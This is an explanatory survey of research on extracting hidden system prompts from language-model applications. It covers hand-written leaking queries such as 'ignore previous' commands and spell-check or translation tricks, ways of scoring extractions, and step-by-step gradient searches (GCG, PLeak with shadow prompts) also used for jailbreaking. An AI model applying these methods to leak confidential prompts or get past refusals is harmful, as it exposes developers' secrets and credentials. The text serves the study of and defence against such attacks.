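# Gradient-optimised queries that extract hidden system prompts

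## What is a hidden system prompt, and what counts as extracting it?

A system prompt is the text that a developer places before a user's message to tell a language model what task to perform and which rules to follow. Chatbots, shopping assistants and coding tools use system prompts, which most of their users never see. System prompt extraction, or prompt leaking, means sending an application a message that makes the model repeat this hidden text. The first people to do it, in 2022, wrote their messages by hand. Later researchers used an algorithm to find messages that worked. They calculated which changes of wording would make a model whose internals they could inspect more likely to repeat its system prompt, then tried the resulting message on applications they could not inspect. A message chosen or optimised to extract a system prompt is called an adversarial query.

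### From query to reply

Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, describe one of these algorithms and write the working of an application as a short formula:

f(q) = f_θ(p ⊕ q)

Here q is the user's query, p is the system prompt, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text end to end. The language model is f_θ, where θ is its weights, the numbers set during training. The application the user interacts with is f.

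Suppose a grocery chain builds a recipe assistant. Its system prompt p might read: "You are Basil, the cooking helper of Marlow Grocers. Suggest recipes with at most eight ingredients. Never recommend another shop." A customer types a query q: "What can I do with half a cabbage?" The application joins p and q, sends them to a model that the chain probably rents from another company, and returns the reply. The customer sees a recipe for cabbage soup but not the system prompt.

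A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until a special token marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply r, with tokens r₁ to rₙ, is therefore a product:

Pr(r | p ⊕ q) = Pr(r₁ | p ⊕ q) × Pr(r₂ | p ⊕ q, r₁) × … × Pr(rₙ | p ⊕ q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

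Every factor in the probability of a reply r is conditioned on the system prompt p. A verbatim leak is the case where r equals p. Any query gives that reply some probability, usually a tiny one, and the attacker wants a query that makes it large. The same mechanism also produces system prompts that never existed, because a model that has begun with "You are a" can continue fluently regardless of what the real prompt contains.

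The way an attacker can search for such a query depends on their access to the model. A person with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of the wanted output. A person with closed-box access can only send queries and read replies. Basil's customers have closed-box access, but they may also have white-box access to another model that they downloaded. PLeak, the method of Hui and colleagues, depends on that combination.

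### Why developers hide the text, and who publishes it

Developers usually hide system prompts for commercial reasons. Many companies build on the same few models, so the system prompt may be most of what sets a product apart, and a competitor who has it can come close to copying the product. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, note that people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces. Hui and colleagues counted 7,165 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts applications by outside developers, and found that the developers of 3,945 of them (55%) had set their system prompts to confidential.

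Some prompts also contain information that should not be in them. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,200 applications for *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* and categorised the contents of the prompts that leaked. All of these prompts contained the application's working logic, while 5.1% exposed the workings of its tools, 4.7% private documents, 2.9% a developer's personal details, and 1.6% credentials. One popular travel planner's prompt included the key to a paid mapping service, which anyone who extracted the prompt could use. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction to keep the text secret.

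Users may have their own reasons to want to see a hidden system prompt. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on a hidden instruction of public rather than commercial interest.

A few developers publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight AI companies and found that Anthropic and xAI did so, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed nothing for their leading systems. Even Anthropic and xAI publish only part of their prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other versions remain unpublished. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon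 Willison (2026) asked the model Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published text did not mention. The model described further blocks of instructions for tools and features that follow the core prompt. This is a model's account of its own input, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok after two incidents in which someone changed them without authorisation. In July 2025 Willison noticed that a sentence which xAI blamed for a run of antisemitic replies appeared nowhere in the published history. This may be why, in April 2026, Willison could still call Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems, though on the institute's count that is too strict.

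### The hand-written attacks

Prompt leaking grew out of prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an instruction that its operator did not intend. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post about remote work. Willison recorded that users immediately began telling the bot to ignore its instructions and say something else, and that it did.

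Two months later Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, turned this game into an experiment. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and built attacks from interchangeable parts: a command to ignore what came before, a row of characters as a separator, and a new task. They distinguished goal hijacking, where the model prints a string of the attacker's choice, from prompt leaking, where it prints its own instructions. Their best hijacking attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and their best leaking attack 23.6%. (*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) puts the second figure at 28.6%; the lower one comes from the page of the organisation that published the work.)

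Success depended heavily on the wording. A bare request to print the instructions worked 2.9% of the time, while a request to spell-check them worked 12.1% of the time. Adding the word "instead" to the spell-check request raised its success rate to 23.6%. Nobody had a theory of why, which is one reason to let an algorithm choose the words.

Zhang and colleagues studied what an ordinary customer with a small budget could do. Their attacker can send about a hundred queries, each in a fresh conversation, and sees only the replies. The researchers wrote five queries, most of them plain requests to repeat the conversation, and used GPT-4 to generate a hundred paraphrases. Sending the whole set to GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per target, but for their thousands of GPT-4 trials they used only the 15 queries that had worked best in development.

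The attack was tested on 11 models with 853 secret prompts from three collections: 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, and 153 role descriptions of the kind developers use. The looser of the study's measures counts a prompt as extracted if at least 90% of its tokens are recovered in the right order. By that measure, the attack's success rate ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B, a small early model, to 95% on Llama-2-chat-70B, and was 86% on GPT-4. Three of the model families, Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, receive special markers that separate the system prompt from the user's text, but these did not prevent extraction.

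None of these secret prompts included an instruction not to reveal them, and no filter checked the replies, so the figures describe undefended applications. The paper also suggests that more capable models leak more, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between leakage and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was only 0.28, and GPT-4 leaked slightly less than GPT-3.5.

### Five ways to score an extraction

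What does it mean to have "recovered" a prompt? Researchers have used several yardsticks, and results under one do not translate into another.

| Measure | What it computes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the attacker's text equals the system prompt, punctuation aside | Share of prompts |
| Substring match | Whether the whole system prompt appears somewhere in the attacker's text | Share of prompts |
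| Extended edit distance | How much editing would turn one text into the other | 0 (identical) to 1 |
| Semantic similarity | The cosine of the angle between two vectors that a separate model computes from the texts | −1 to 1 (closest) |
| ROUGE-L recall | The longest run of tokens that both texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the system prompt | 0 to 1 (closest) |

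The first four definitions come from Hui and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues use the fifth, with a success threshold of 90%. They also use a stricter test that they call exact match. It requires every sentence of the system prompt to appear somewhere in the attacker's text but allows any amount of extra text, so it is closer to the table's substring match than to its exact match.

The choice of test can change the reported success rate. On Vicuna-1.5-13B, an open model, Zhang and colleagues' attack recovered 94.2% of prompts by the looser test and 42.5% by the stricter one. Some of that gap reflects missing text, and some reflects trivial differences, since a stray capital letter or space is enough to fail the stricter test. Hui and colleagues later tried the older hand-written queries on 50 real applications on Poe. Perez and Ribeiro's queries extracted the full system prompt in 16% of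 cases, but with nothing added in only 2%. The corresponding figures for Zhang and colleagues' queries were 24% and 20%, far below their laboratory results. The two studies measured success differently, the Poe applications were finished products on a variety of models, and Hui and colleagues could not tell whether filters interfered.

Measures that count shared words can score an extraction with the opposite meaning above a faithful one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a constructed example. The true prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. One supposed extraction keeps nearly every word but tells the agent to refuse each step, and it scores 84.00 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. Another expresses the original instruction faithfully in other words, inside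 a set of formatting tags, and scores 27.27.

If "user's" counts as two words, the true prompt has 22 words and its opposite has 28, and they share 21 words in the same order. This version of ROUGE-L balances recall against the length of the attacker's text, which gives 2 × 21 / (22 + 28) = 0.84. Recall alone is higher, at 21 out of 22, or 95%, so the opposite text would pass Zhang and colleagues' 90% threshold for a successful extraction.

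One invented example doesn't show how often this happens. An attack that makes a model repeat its prompt verbatim will seldom insert "refuse" before every verb, so this error probably doesn't affect the older results. It is more likely with attacks that guess a prompt from a model's behaviour, which is partly how Li and colleagues' proposed method, ExtraHerO, works. Li and colleagues recommend scoring the meaning of the text as a whole and counting how many of the prompt's structural keywords, such as the names of tools and rules, the attacker has found.

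The paper's sample outputs suggest that these scores can mislead too. In one example, the target was the prompt of a warehouse stock assistant. ExtraHerO recovered the assistant's three functions and the order in which it calls them, and scored 85 out of 100 for overall meaning. An older attack scored 83 on the same measure, although it obtained only an empty stock report, with "N/A" for the product and the stock level and a note that the model lacked the information to answer. ExtraHerO also scored the full 100 on keywords, even though its version added duties that weren't in the original, such as regulatory compliance and supplier reliability, because this kind of keyword score penalises omissions but not additions.

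Another way to judge an extraction is to ignore the wording and look at what the text does. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), a study of the custom chatbots in OpenAI's store, counts an extraction as successful if a chatbot rebuilt from the extracted text behaves like the original. That is the right test for someone who wants to clone a product, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the prompt contains a certain sentence.

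### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

All the scores above require the original prompt, which a real attacker does not have. The attacker has only a reply that looks like a system prompt, which the model may have invented, since language models are good at writing plausible ones.

The main way to tell a real prompt from one the model made up is to try different queries, because a made-up prompt should change from query to query and a real one should not. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, DeBERTa, on 16,000 extraction attempts for which they knew the true prompt. It estimates how much of the secret prompt one attempt contains, given the other attempts on the same target, and the attacker keeps the attempt with the highest estimate. When that estimate was 90% or more, the extraction was correct over 90% of the time on each model in their main comparison except Alpaca-7B,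 where the figure was 80%.

They also tried a version of this on commercial products, asking for the prompt in languages such as Japanese or Finnish, partly to get past filters that look for English text. If the replies agree after translation back into English, the attacker can be fairly confident in them. Their extractions from Claude 3 Sonnet closely matched its published prompt, but every one lacked the same three sentences and had the same extra one. Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the days between its publication and the test, which would make the extraction more up to date than the official text, but nobody outside the company could check this.

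Yang and colleagues faced the problem on a larger scale and used a fixed rule. They asked developers for confirmation where they could reach them. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times, required at least seven replies with consistent content, and had two researchers review the logs separately. This screens out text that the model invents at random, but it is less effective when the wrong text is consistent. A model could invent the same text every time, and a developer can plant a decoy prompt for attackers to find, so even ten identical replies would not prove that the text is the real prompt.

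The attacker can also give the extracted text to a model as a system prompt and compare the replies with those of the real application. Zhang and colleagues used this comparison to find out which model an application runs on. They set up 60 applications on six models, ran each extracted prompt on all six, and picked the model whose replies shared the most wording with the application's own. They identified the right model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The comparison can't fully confirm that the extracted prompt is correct, because two different prompts can produce the same answers to every question the attacker asks. For example, a copy of Basil without the rule about other shops would give the same recipe for cabbage soup.

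## How can gradients guide a search over words?

Text changes in whole tokens. A user can type "soup" or "soap" but nothing in between, so an attacker looking for a query that makes a model repeat its system prompt has to choose from a finite list of texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹², or about 10⁵⁴, possible 12-token queries. Testing a billion of them every second would take more than 10³⁷ years.

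Improving an existing query one token at a time is more realistic but still slow. There are 12 × 31,999, or about 384,000, ways to swap one token in a 12-token query, and testing each one takes a full run of the model. An attacker with white-box access to a model can use gradients to estimate the effect of all 384,000 swaps from one forward and one backward pass, then test only the few hundred that look best.

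### Embeddings, loss and gradient

A model first replaces each token in its input with that token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Everything after that is arithmetic, so a small change in these numbers produces a small change in the output, whereas replacing a word can change the output a lot.

The search also needs a score. Suppose a researcher who already knows the prompt of Basil, the recipe assistant, wants a query that makes the model open its reply with "You are Basil". With the current query, the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the whole opening has a probability of 0.05. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

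L = −log Pr(target | p ⊕ q) = −log 0.2 − log 0.5 − log 0.5 ≈ 3.0

A target that the model is certain to produce has a loss of 0, and the loss rises as the target becomes less probable.

For each number in an embedding, the gradient, written ∇L, contains the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Software computes the gradient in a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the model's layers to the input. One pass gives the gradient at every token position.

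Gradient descent can adjust a query's vectors as it adjusts a model's weights in training. This lowers the loss, but it usually produces vectors that belong to no token in the vocabulary. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, calls these soft tokens and uses them as an upper bound on what real text could achieve, since nobody can type one into a chat window. Converting them back into real tokens can undo the gain. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried two methods that optimise continuous vectors, and neither made a model produce any of 100 target strings exactly.

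### Estimating the effect of one swap

The more successful methods stay with real tokens and use the gradient only to guess which swap will help. Let e be the embedding of the current token and e′ the embedding of a candidate to replace it. If the loss changed at a constant rate all the way from e to e′, the swap would change it by

(e′ − e) · ∇L

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The rate is not really constant, so this is only an estimate, and it tends to get worse as the distance between the two embeddings grows.

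An invented example shows what can go wrong. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but here they have two. The current token is at (1, 0), the loss is 3.0 and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). The vocabulary has four other tokens:

| Candidate | e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
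| C | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 2.5 | not tested |
| D | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 3.5 | not tested |

For candidate A, the sum is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1.0) = −1.5, the lowest of the four estimates. The search keeps the best two candidates, A and B, and runs the model on each. A raises the loss slightly, from 3.0 to 3.1, while B lowers it to 2.4, so the search picks B. The probability of the target rises from about 5% to about 9%. Choosing by the estimate alone would have meant picking A and making the query worse. C might have beaten B, but the search did not run the model on C because its estimate was not among the best two.

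### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool a model that sorted news stories into four topics. It swaps single characters to raise the loss on the correct topic, whereas later attacks lower the loss on a wanted output. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible swap. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" took the model from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". To find several swaps that work together, *HotFlip* used beam search, which keeps the few best altered texts at each step instead of only one.

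HotFlip needs a new alteration for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for one short sequence that would have the same effect on any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples to favour tokens that helped on most of them, then chose among the leading candidates by their true loss on the batch. One target model judged whether a second sentence followed from a first. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, the model labelled 99.43% of the pairs that did follow as contradictions. A prompt-extraction query similarly has to work across different system prompts, because the attacker writes it without knowing which one the model has been given.

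Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the search to find out what models know. They looked for words that, placed after a film review, would lead a model to fill in a blank according to the reviewer's opinion. Their procedure takes one position at a time, lists the tokens with the best estimated scores, runs the model on each, and keeps the text with the best true score. The words it found gave the model RoBERTa an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for a template the researchers wrote by hand.

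Zou and colleagues applied almost the same procedure to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the request and optimises it so that the reply begins with an agreement such as "Sure, here is". With its standard settings it works like this:

1. Start with 20 placeholder tokens, such as exclamation marks.
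2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
3. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, and make 512 copies of the text with one swap in each.
5. Run the model on every copy to find its true loss.
6. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and go back to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

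GCG differs substantially from AutoPrompt only in how it distributes its 512 tests. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and runs all the tests there, while GCG spreads them over every position. This small change had a large effect when Zou and colleagues used each method to try to make a model print an exact string. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is harder to jailbreak, the figures were 57% and 3%.

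The exact-string test is the experiment in that paper closest to prompt extraction, because the optimised tokens make up the whole user message and only a verbatim output counts as success. Extraction is easier in one way, since the system prompt is already in the model's input and the query only has to make the model copy it. But system prompts are usually much longer than the test's strings, which averaged 16 tokens.

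GCG searches for a single text that works on many requests by summing the gradients and losses over several of them. It adds a new request only when the text works on the earlier ones. PLeak adapts this kind of search to extract hidden system prompts.

### How much does the gradient contribute?

The estimate is very rough. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the estimated ranking of the tokens on GCG's shortlists with their true ranking. They measured an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

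They attribute this to the estimate being least reliable for tokens whose embeddings are far from the current one. They added a penalty that grows with distance, and agreement rose to 0.285. The same penalty would have corrected the example above, where candidate A is about 1.41 units from the current token and B is 1 unit away. With a penalty of 2 per unit, A scores −1.5 + 2.83 = 1.33 and B scores −1.0 + 2 = 1.0, so B ranks first with the lower score.

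*TAO-Attack* (2026) proposes a different correction, ranking candidates by the direction of the step first and by its length second. The dot product mixes the two, so a distant token can rank highly even if it lies in a poor direction. The correction would not have helped in the example, because A also has the better direction.

The agreement of 0.044 covers only tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted, so it doesn't show that the gradient is useless. The gradient may be most useful earlier, when it cuts the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256. Some evidence for this comes from another field. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG to find texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Within the shortlist, a token's rank hardly affected its chance of being an improvement, although the biggest improvements came disproportionately from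 the top. When tokens were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens with good estimates.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, tested the gradient's contribution more directly. They ran 14 search methods with equal compute on four open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached on jailbreaking tasks. HotFlip came last. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and PAL, a variant that draws its candidates slightly differently, had the best, at about 3. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5, roughly level with GCG.

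So a method with no gradient can match GCG. PAL still beats RAL by about two ranks, and any gap above 1.48 is statistically significant in this comparison, so the gradient does help. But much of the strength of these methods seems to come from testing hundreds of swaps and keeping the best. An attacker using RAL still needs a model of their own, because each test requires the probabilities that the model gives to the target's tokens, and a chat application normally returns only text.

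*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this tolerance for error by skipping the backward pass and predicting the gradient from numbers the forward pass has already produced. The prediction needn't be exact, because the search still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep. But at GCG's standard settings, skipping the backward pass must save little computation, because each round has only one, compared with more than 500 forward passes.

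### Cost and dead ends

A standard GCG run tests 512 texts in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, timed it at 9.2 seconds per round for Llama-2-7B-Chat on one high-end graphics processor, or about 77 minutes for 500 rounds. Without a shortlist, testing every single-token swap in a 20-token text would take over three hours per round at the same speed.

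The 512 tests take up most of that time, so Zhao and colleagues used a much smaller model, GPT-2, to screen the candidates first. In each round, they compare how the two models rank a small sample of candidates. If the rankings agree, they use GPT-2 to discard most of the rest. If not, they test more of them on the large model. This made the search 3.5 times faster. Unexpectedly, it also raised the success rate on individual harmful requests from 69% to 81%. The researchers guess that the extra randomness keeps the search from getting stuck.

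Other changes cut the number of tests. Li and colleagues' Faster-GCG draws more often from the top of each shortlist and never tests the same text twice, whereas GCG repeats texts about 6% of the time. With these changes and the distance penalty, Faster-GCG jailbroke five open models 78.1% of the time on average, using 32,000 tests per request, an eighth of the usual number. *Mask-GCG* (2025) shortens the text by learning which positions have little effect and removing them.

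A search can get stuck because it changes one token at a time and always takes the best available option. To get from "good morning" to "thank you" one word at a time, it would have to pass through "thank morning" or "good you", which are both worse than the starting text. A text that no single swap can improve is a local minimum, even if a much better text is only two swaps away. Cardoso and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran GCG several times from the same text. The runs reached different results, and the typical gap between the best and worst was a fifth of the feature's strongest known activation.

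One remedy is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a slightly worse candidate text. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, the difference was within the margin of error.

Restarting the search several times may work better than one long run. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one run of 500 rounds with ten runs of 30, then continued the four most promising for another 50 rounds each, keeping the total at 500. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they optimised on, rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. The researchers also changed how they chose the winning text, giving extra weight to the requests on which a text did worst, and a partial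 version of this change accounted for some of the gain.

By 2026, researchers were also using AI agents to design the search. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published methods and asked them to write better ones within a fixed computing budget. The researchers then tested the new methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best new algorithm made the model print the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, even though the agent had developed the algorithm on other models with random target strings.

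Most of this progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local minima, such as perturbing the text when the loss stops falling. The library also mattered. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 with the library, but only to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone.

### Why a low loss can still fail

All of these methods search for text with a low loss, but such text doesn't always produce the target. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, traced many failures to the first token of the reply. The loss scores each target token as if the model had already written all the earlier ones correctly, but in a real reply the model continues from whatever it has written.

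A query with a lower loss can be worse at making the model print the target. In an invented example with a ten-token target, query X gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and each of the other nine 0.99, while query Y gives the first token 0.6 and each of the others 0.85. GCG would keep X because its loss is lower, at 1.7 against 2.0. But if X also gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 as the first word, an application that always picks the most probable token will open with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal instead of the target. With Y, the same application prints all ten target tokens, because each has a probability above one half.

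Liao and Sun responded by keeping every text that GCG tested, not only the one with the lowest loss. On 30 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate rose from 20% to 77%. That comparison favours their method, because it counts a request as a success if any one of a huge number of texts works. Still, they found over 12,000 working texts per request on average, so GCG had been discarding many that worked. An attacker can sort through them on their own model, but can try only a few on someone else's application without drawing attention.

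A further problem in jailbreaking is that a model can print "Sure, here is" and then refuse to give the attacker what they want, as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) points out. *AdvPrefix* (2024) reports that texts with a lower loss avoided outright refusals, but over 80% of attempts still failed because more of the replies were incomplete or off the point.

A better target text helps the search. When Ben-Tov and Sharif took theirs from a jailbroken copy of the same model, the typical optimised text worked on over 1.5 times as many new requests. Changing the loss formula made no consistent difference. Akar optimised for a pattern of activity inside the model instead of a target text, which worked almost perfectly for making models answer in German but only partly for getting past refusals.

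Prompt extraction should suffer less from this second problem, because the target is the text the attacker wants. The first-token problem remains, and it can also make the loss high when an attack succeeds. For example, if Basil replied "Sure! My instructions are:" and then printed its whole prompt, the loss for a reply that starts with "You are Basil" could still be high.

The loss is more reliable for comparing search methods than for choosing between individual texts. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked their 14 methods by loss and by jailbreaking success, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. But calculating the loss requires the target text, which a customer who wants Basil's system prompt doesn't have.

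## How can a query be optimised for a system prompt the attacker has never seen?

A customer who wants Basil's system prompt can't compute a query's loss or gradient, because both require the target text, which is the secret prompt itself. Trying the query on Basil and reading the reply doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues point out that someone who receives a plausible system prompt has nothing to compare it with, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak can usually see whether the reply contains the forbidden content.

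PLeak, the method of Hui and colleagues, optimises the query on other system prompts. The attacker collects these prompts, searches for one query that makes their own model repeat every one of them, and then sends that query to the real application.

### Shadow prompts and a shadow model

The collected texts are called shadow prompts, and the attacker's own model is called the shadow model. Someone attacking Basil might download Llama 2 and take 16 role descriptions from a public list, such as a travel guide, a chess coach and a spelling corrector. Giving the shadow model one of these descriptions as its system prompt creates an imitation application. The attacker knows the prompts of all 16 imitations and can calculate gradients for them.

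The search looks for the query q with the lowest loss over the whole set:

L(q) = −Σ (1/n) × [log Pr(p₁ | p ⊕ q) + log Pr(p₂ | p ⊕ q, p₁) + … + log Pr(pₙ | p ⊕ q, p₁, …, pₙ₋₁)]

Σ sums over all the shadow prompts. Each shadow prompt p has n tokens, p₁ to pₙ, and Pr is the probability that the shadow model assigns to a token. As before, p ⊕ q is the system prompt followed by the query. Every shadow prompt appears in the formula twice, once as the hidden text in the model's input and once, token by token, as the reply the attacker wants.

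The factor 1/n turns each prompt's total into an average per token. Suppose one shadow prompt has 20 tokens and another has 200, and the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 21.1, so without the factor the long prompt would count ten times as much in the search. With it, both count as 0.105. However, the loss then no longer reflects the chance of a complete copy. A model that samples tokens from these probabilities would reproduce the short prompt about 12% of the time and the long one practically never, even though both have the same loss.

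Basil's prompt appears nowhere in the formula. The attacker hopes that a query that works on all the shadow prompts will also work on another prompt. This is reasonable to expect because PLeak's queries have between 8 and 16 tokens, far too few to contain 16 prompts of 77 tokens each. A query that makes the model repeat all of them must therefore work in a more general way, such as by telling the model to repeat whatever came before.

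With only two or three shadow prompts, the search can more easily settle on wording that works only for those few. When Hui and colleagues raised the number from two to eight, with role descriptions as prompts and Llama 2 as the model, exact matches on other prompts rose from 40% to 73%. The paper also reports 73% for its default of 16, so the second eight seem to have added nothing, unless both figures come from the same run.

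A query optimised on shadow prompts can fail if the real prompt is unlike them, a mismatch that Yang and colleagues call the surrogate gap. It can also fail if the application runs on a different model from the one used for optimisation, since that model may respond differently to the same query. An attacker who doesn't know which model Basil runs on faces both risks.

Shadow prompts are useful even without gradients. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote five new queries in each of 100 rounds, building on the ones that had leaked the most from ten known system prompts. Leakage from those ten prompts was soon almost complete. The researchers then tried the best queries on ten prompts that they hadn't used in the search.

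Yang and colleagues also set up an attacker who had no known prompts and used a second model to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each reply looked like a leak. This attacker can work directly on the target application, so there is no gap between a surrogate and the target, but the rating can't reliably distinguish a real prompt from a convincing invention. They therefore calculated how well the attacker would have done by always picking the reply closest to the true prompt, which no real attacker could do.

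### Why copying is harder than complying

Many different replies can count as a successful jailbreak, so the exact words don't matter. Zou and colleagues optimised only for an agreeable opening, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will probably go on to produce the harmful content in some form. An extraction, however, has only one correct answer. If Basil's reply allows ten ingredients instead of eight, it is wrong even though it reads just as well.

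Small chances of error also add up over a long text. The role descriptions in Hui and colleagues' tests averaged about 77 tokens. Suppose the application picks each token at random according to its probability, which is known as sampling, and the correct token has a probability of 0.99 every time. The chance of a perfect copy is then

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46

or 46%. At 0.95 per token, which still sounds good, it is only 2%.

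An application that always picks the most probable token avoids this compounding. The correct token only has to be the most probable one, so a probability of 0.6 works as well as 0.99. If the correct token is the most probable at all 77 positions, the application prints the whole prompt every time. But if another token is more probable at any position, every attempt with that query fails there. With sampling, the same query can succeed on a later attempt. If each attempt has a 46% chance of producing a perfect copy, three attempts give an 84% chance of at least one. At 2% per attempt, it takes about 36 attempts to reach a 50% chance.

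Hui and colleagues tested how the method of picking tokens affects extraction from Llama 2. When the application used beam search, which keeps several partial replies and returns the one that is most probable as a whole, 97% of the system prompts appeared in full, compared with 65% under sampling. For prompts of this length, 65% corresponds to a probability of a little over 0.99 of getting each token right, so even a small error rate per token made the query fail on about a third of the prompts. An attacker normally can't choose which method an application uses.

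A perfect copy is much less likely for longer prompts. Li and colleagues collected prompts from commercial services, some of which run to 4,000 tokens or more. At 4,000 tokens, a 0.99 probability of reproducing each token correctly makes a perfect copy practically impossible, and even 0.9998 gives only a 45% chance. Li and colleagues also ran an older attack, not PLeak, on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens up to these commercial prompts. The extracted text became less faithful as complexity increased. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the more complex prompts also had more structure, and the top two levels included defences, so length may not be the main cause.

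All of these figures are based on each token having its own fixed chance of error. In practice, the main difficulty is getting the model to start copying. Once it has copied the first 30 tokens of a text, it will probably copy the 31st correctly, because the partial copy is a strong hint about what comes next.

### Growing the target

Hui and colleagues optimise the query with a method they call incremental search. They argue that the first tokens of a system prompt matter most, since a model that has produced them tends to complete the rest. So the search begins with a short target, the first t tokens of each shadow prompt, and lengthens it in steps. The loss is the same as before, but averaged over the first t tokens instead of all n.

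For role descriptions, with the default settings, it works like this:

1. Start with a query of 12 random tokens.
2. Set the target to the first 30 tokens of every shadow prompt.
3. At the first position in the query, use the gradient to shortlist the k replacement tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
4. Discard any of an unwanted type, such as words that aren't English, then run the model on the rest and keep the one with the lowest true loss.
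5. Do the same at the other 11 positions, and go round again until the query stops changing.
6. Add 30 tokens to the target and return to step 3 with the current query, until the target reaches the length of the longest shadow prompt.

The shortlist uses the same linear estimate as GCG, which Hui and colleagues name as their inspiration, but going through the positions in turn is closer to AutoPrompt. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the search takes about two hours on one high-end graphics processor.

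A short target may help partly because of the first-token problem that Liao and Sun found in jailbreaking. The loss for each token takes the earlier target tokens as given, so a late token may be easy to predict whatever the query contains. When the loss is averaged over 77 tokens, many easy late tokens can hide a bad start. Averaging over 30 tokens gives the opening more than twice the weight. Hui and colleagues explain the benefit differently, saying that smaller steps keep the search out of local minima.

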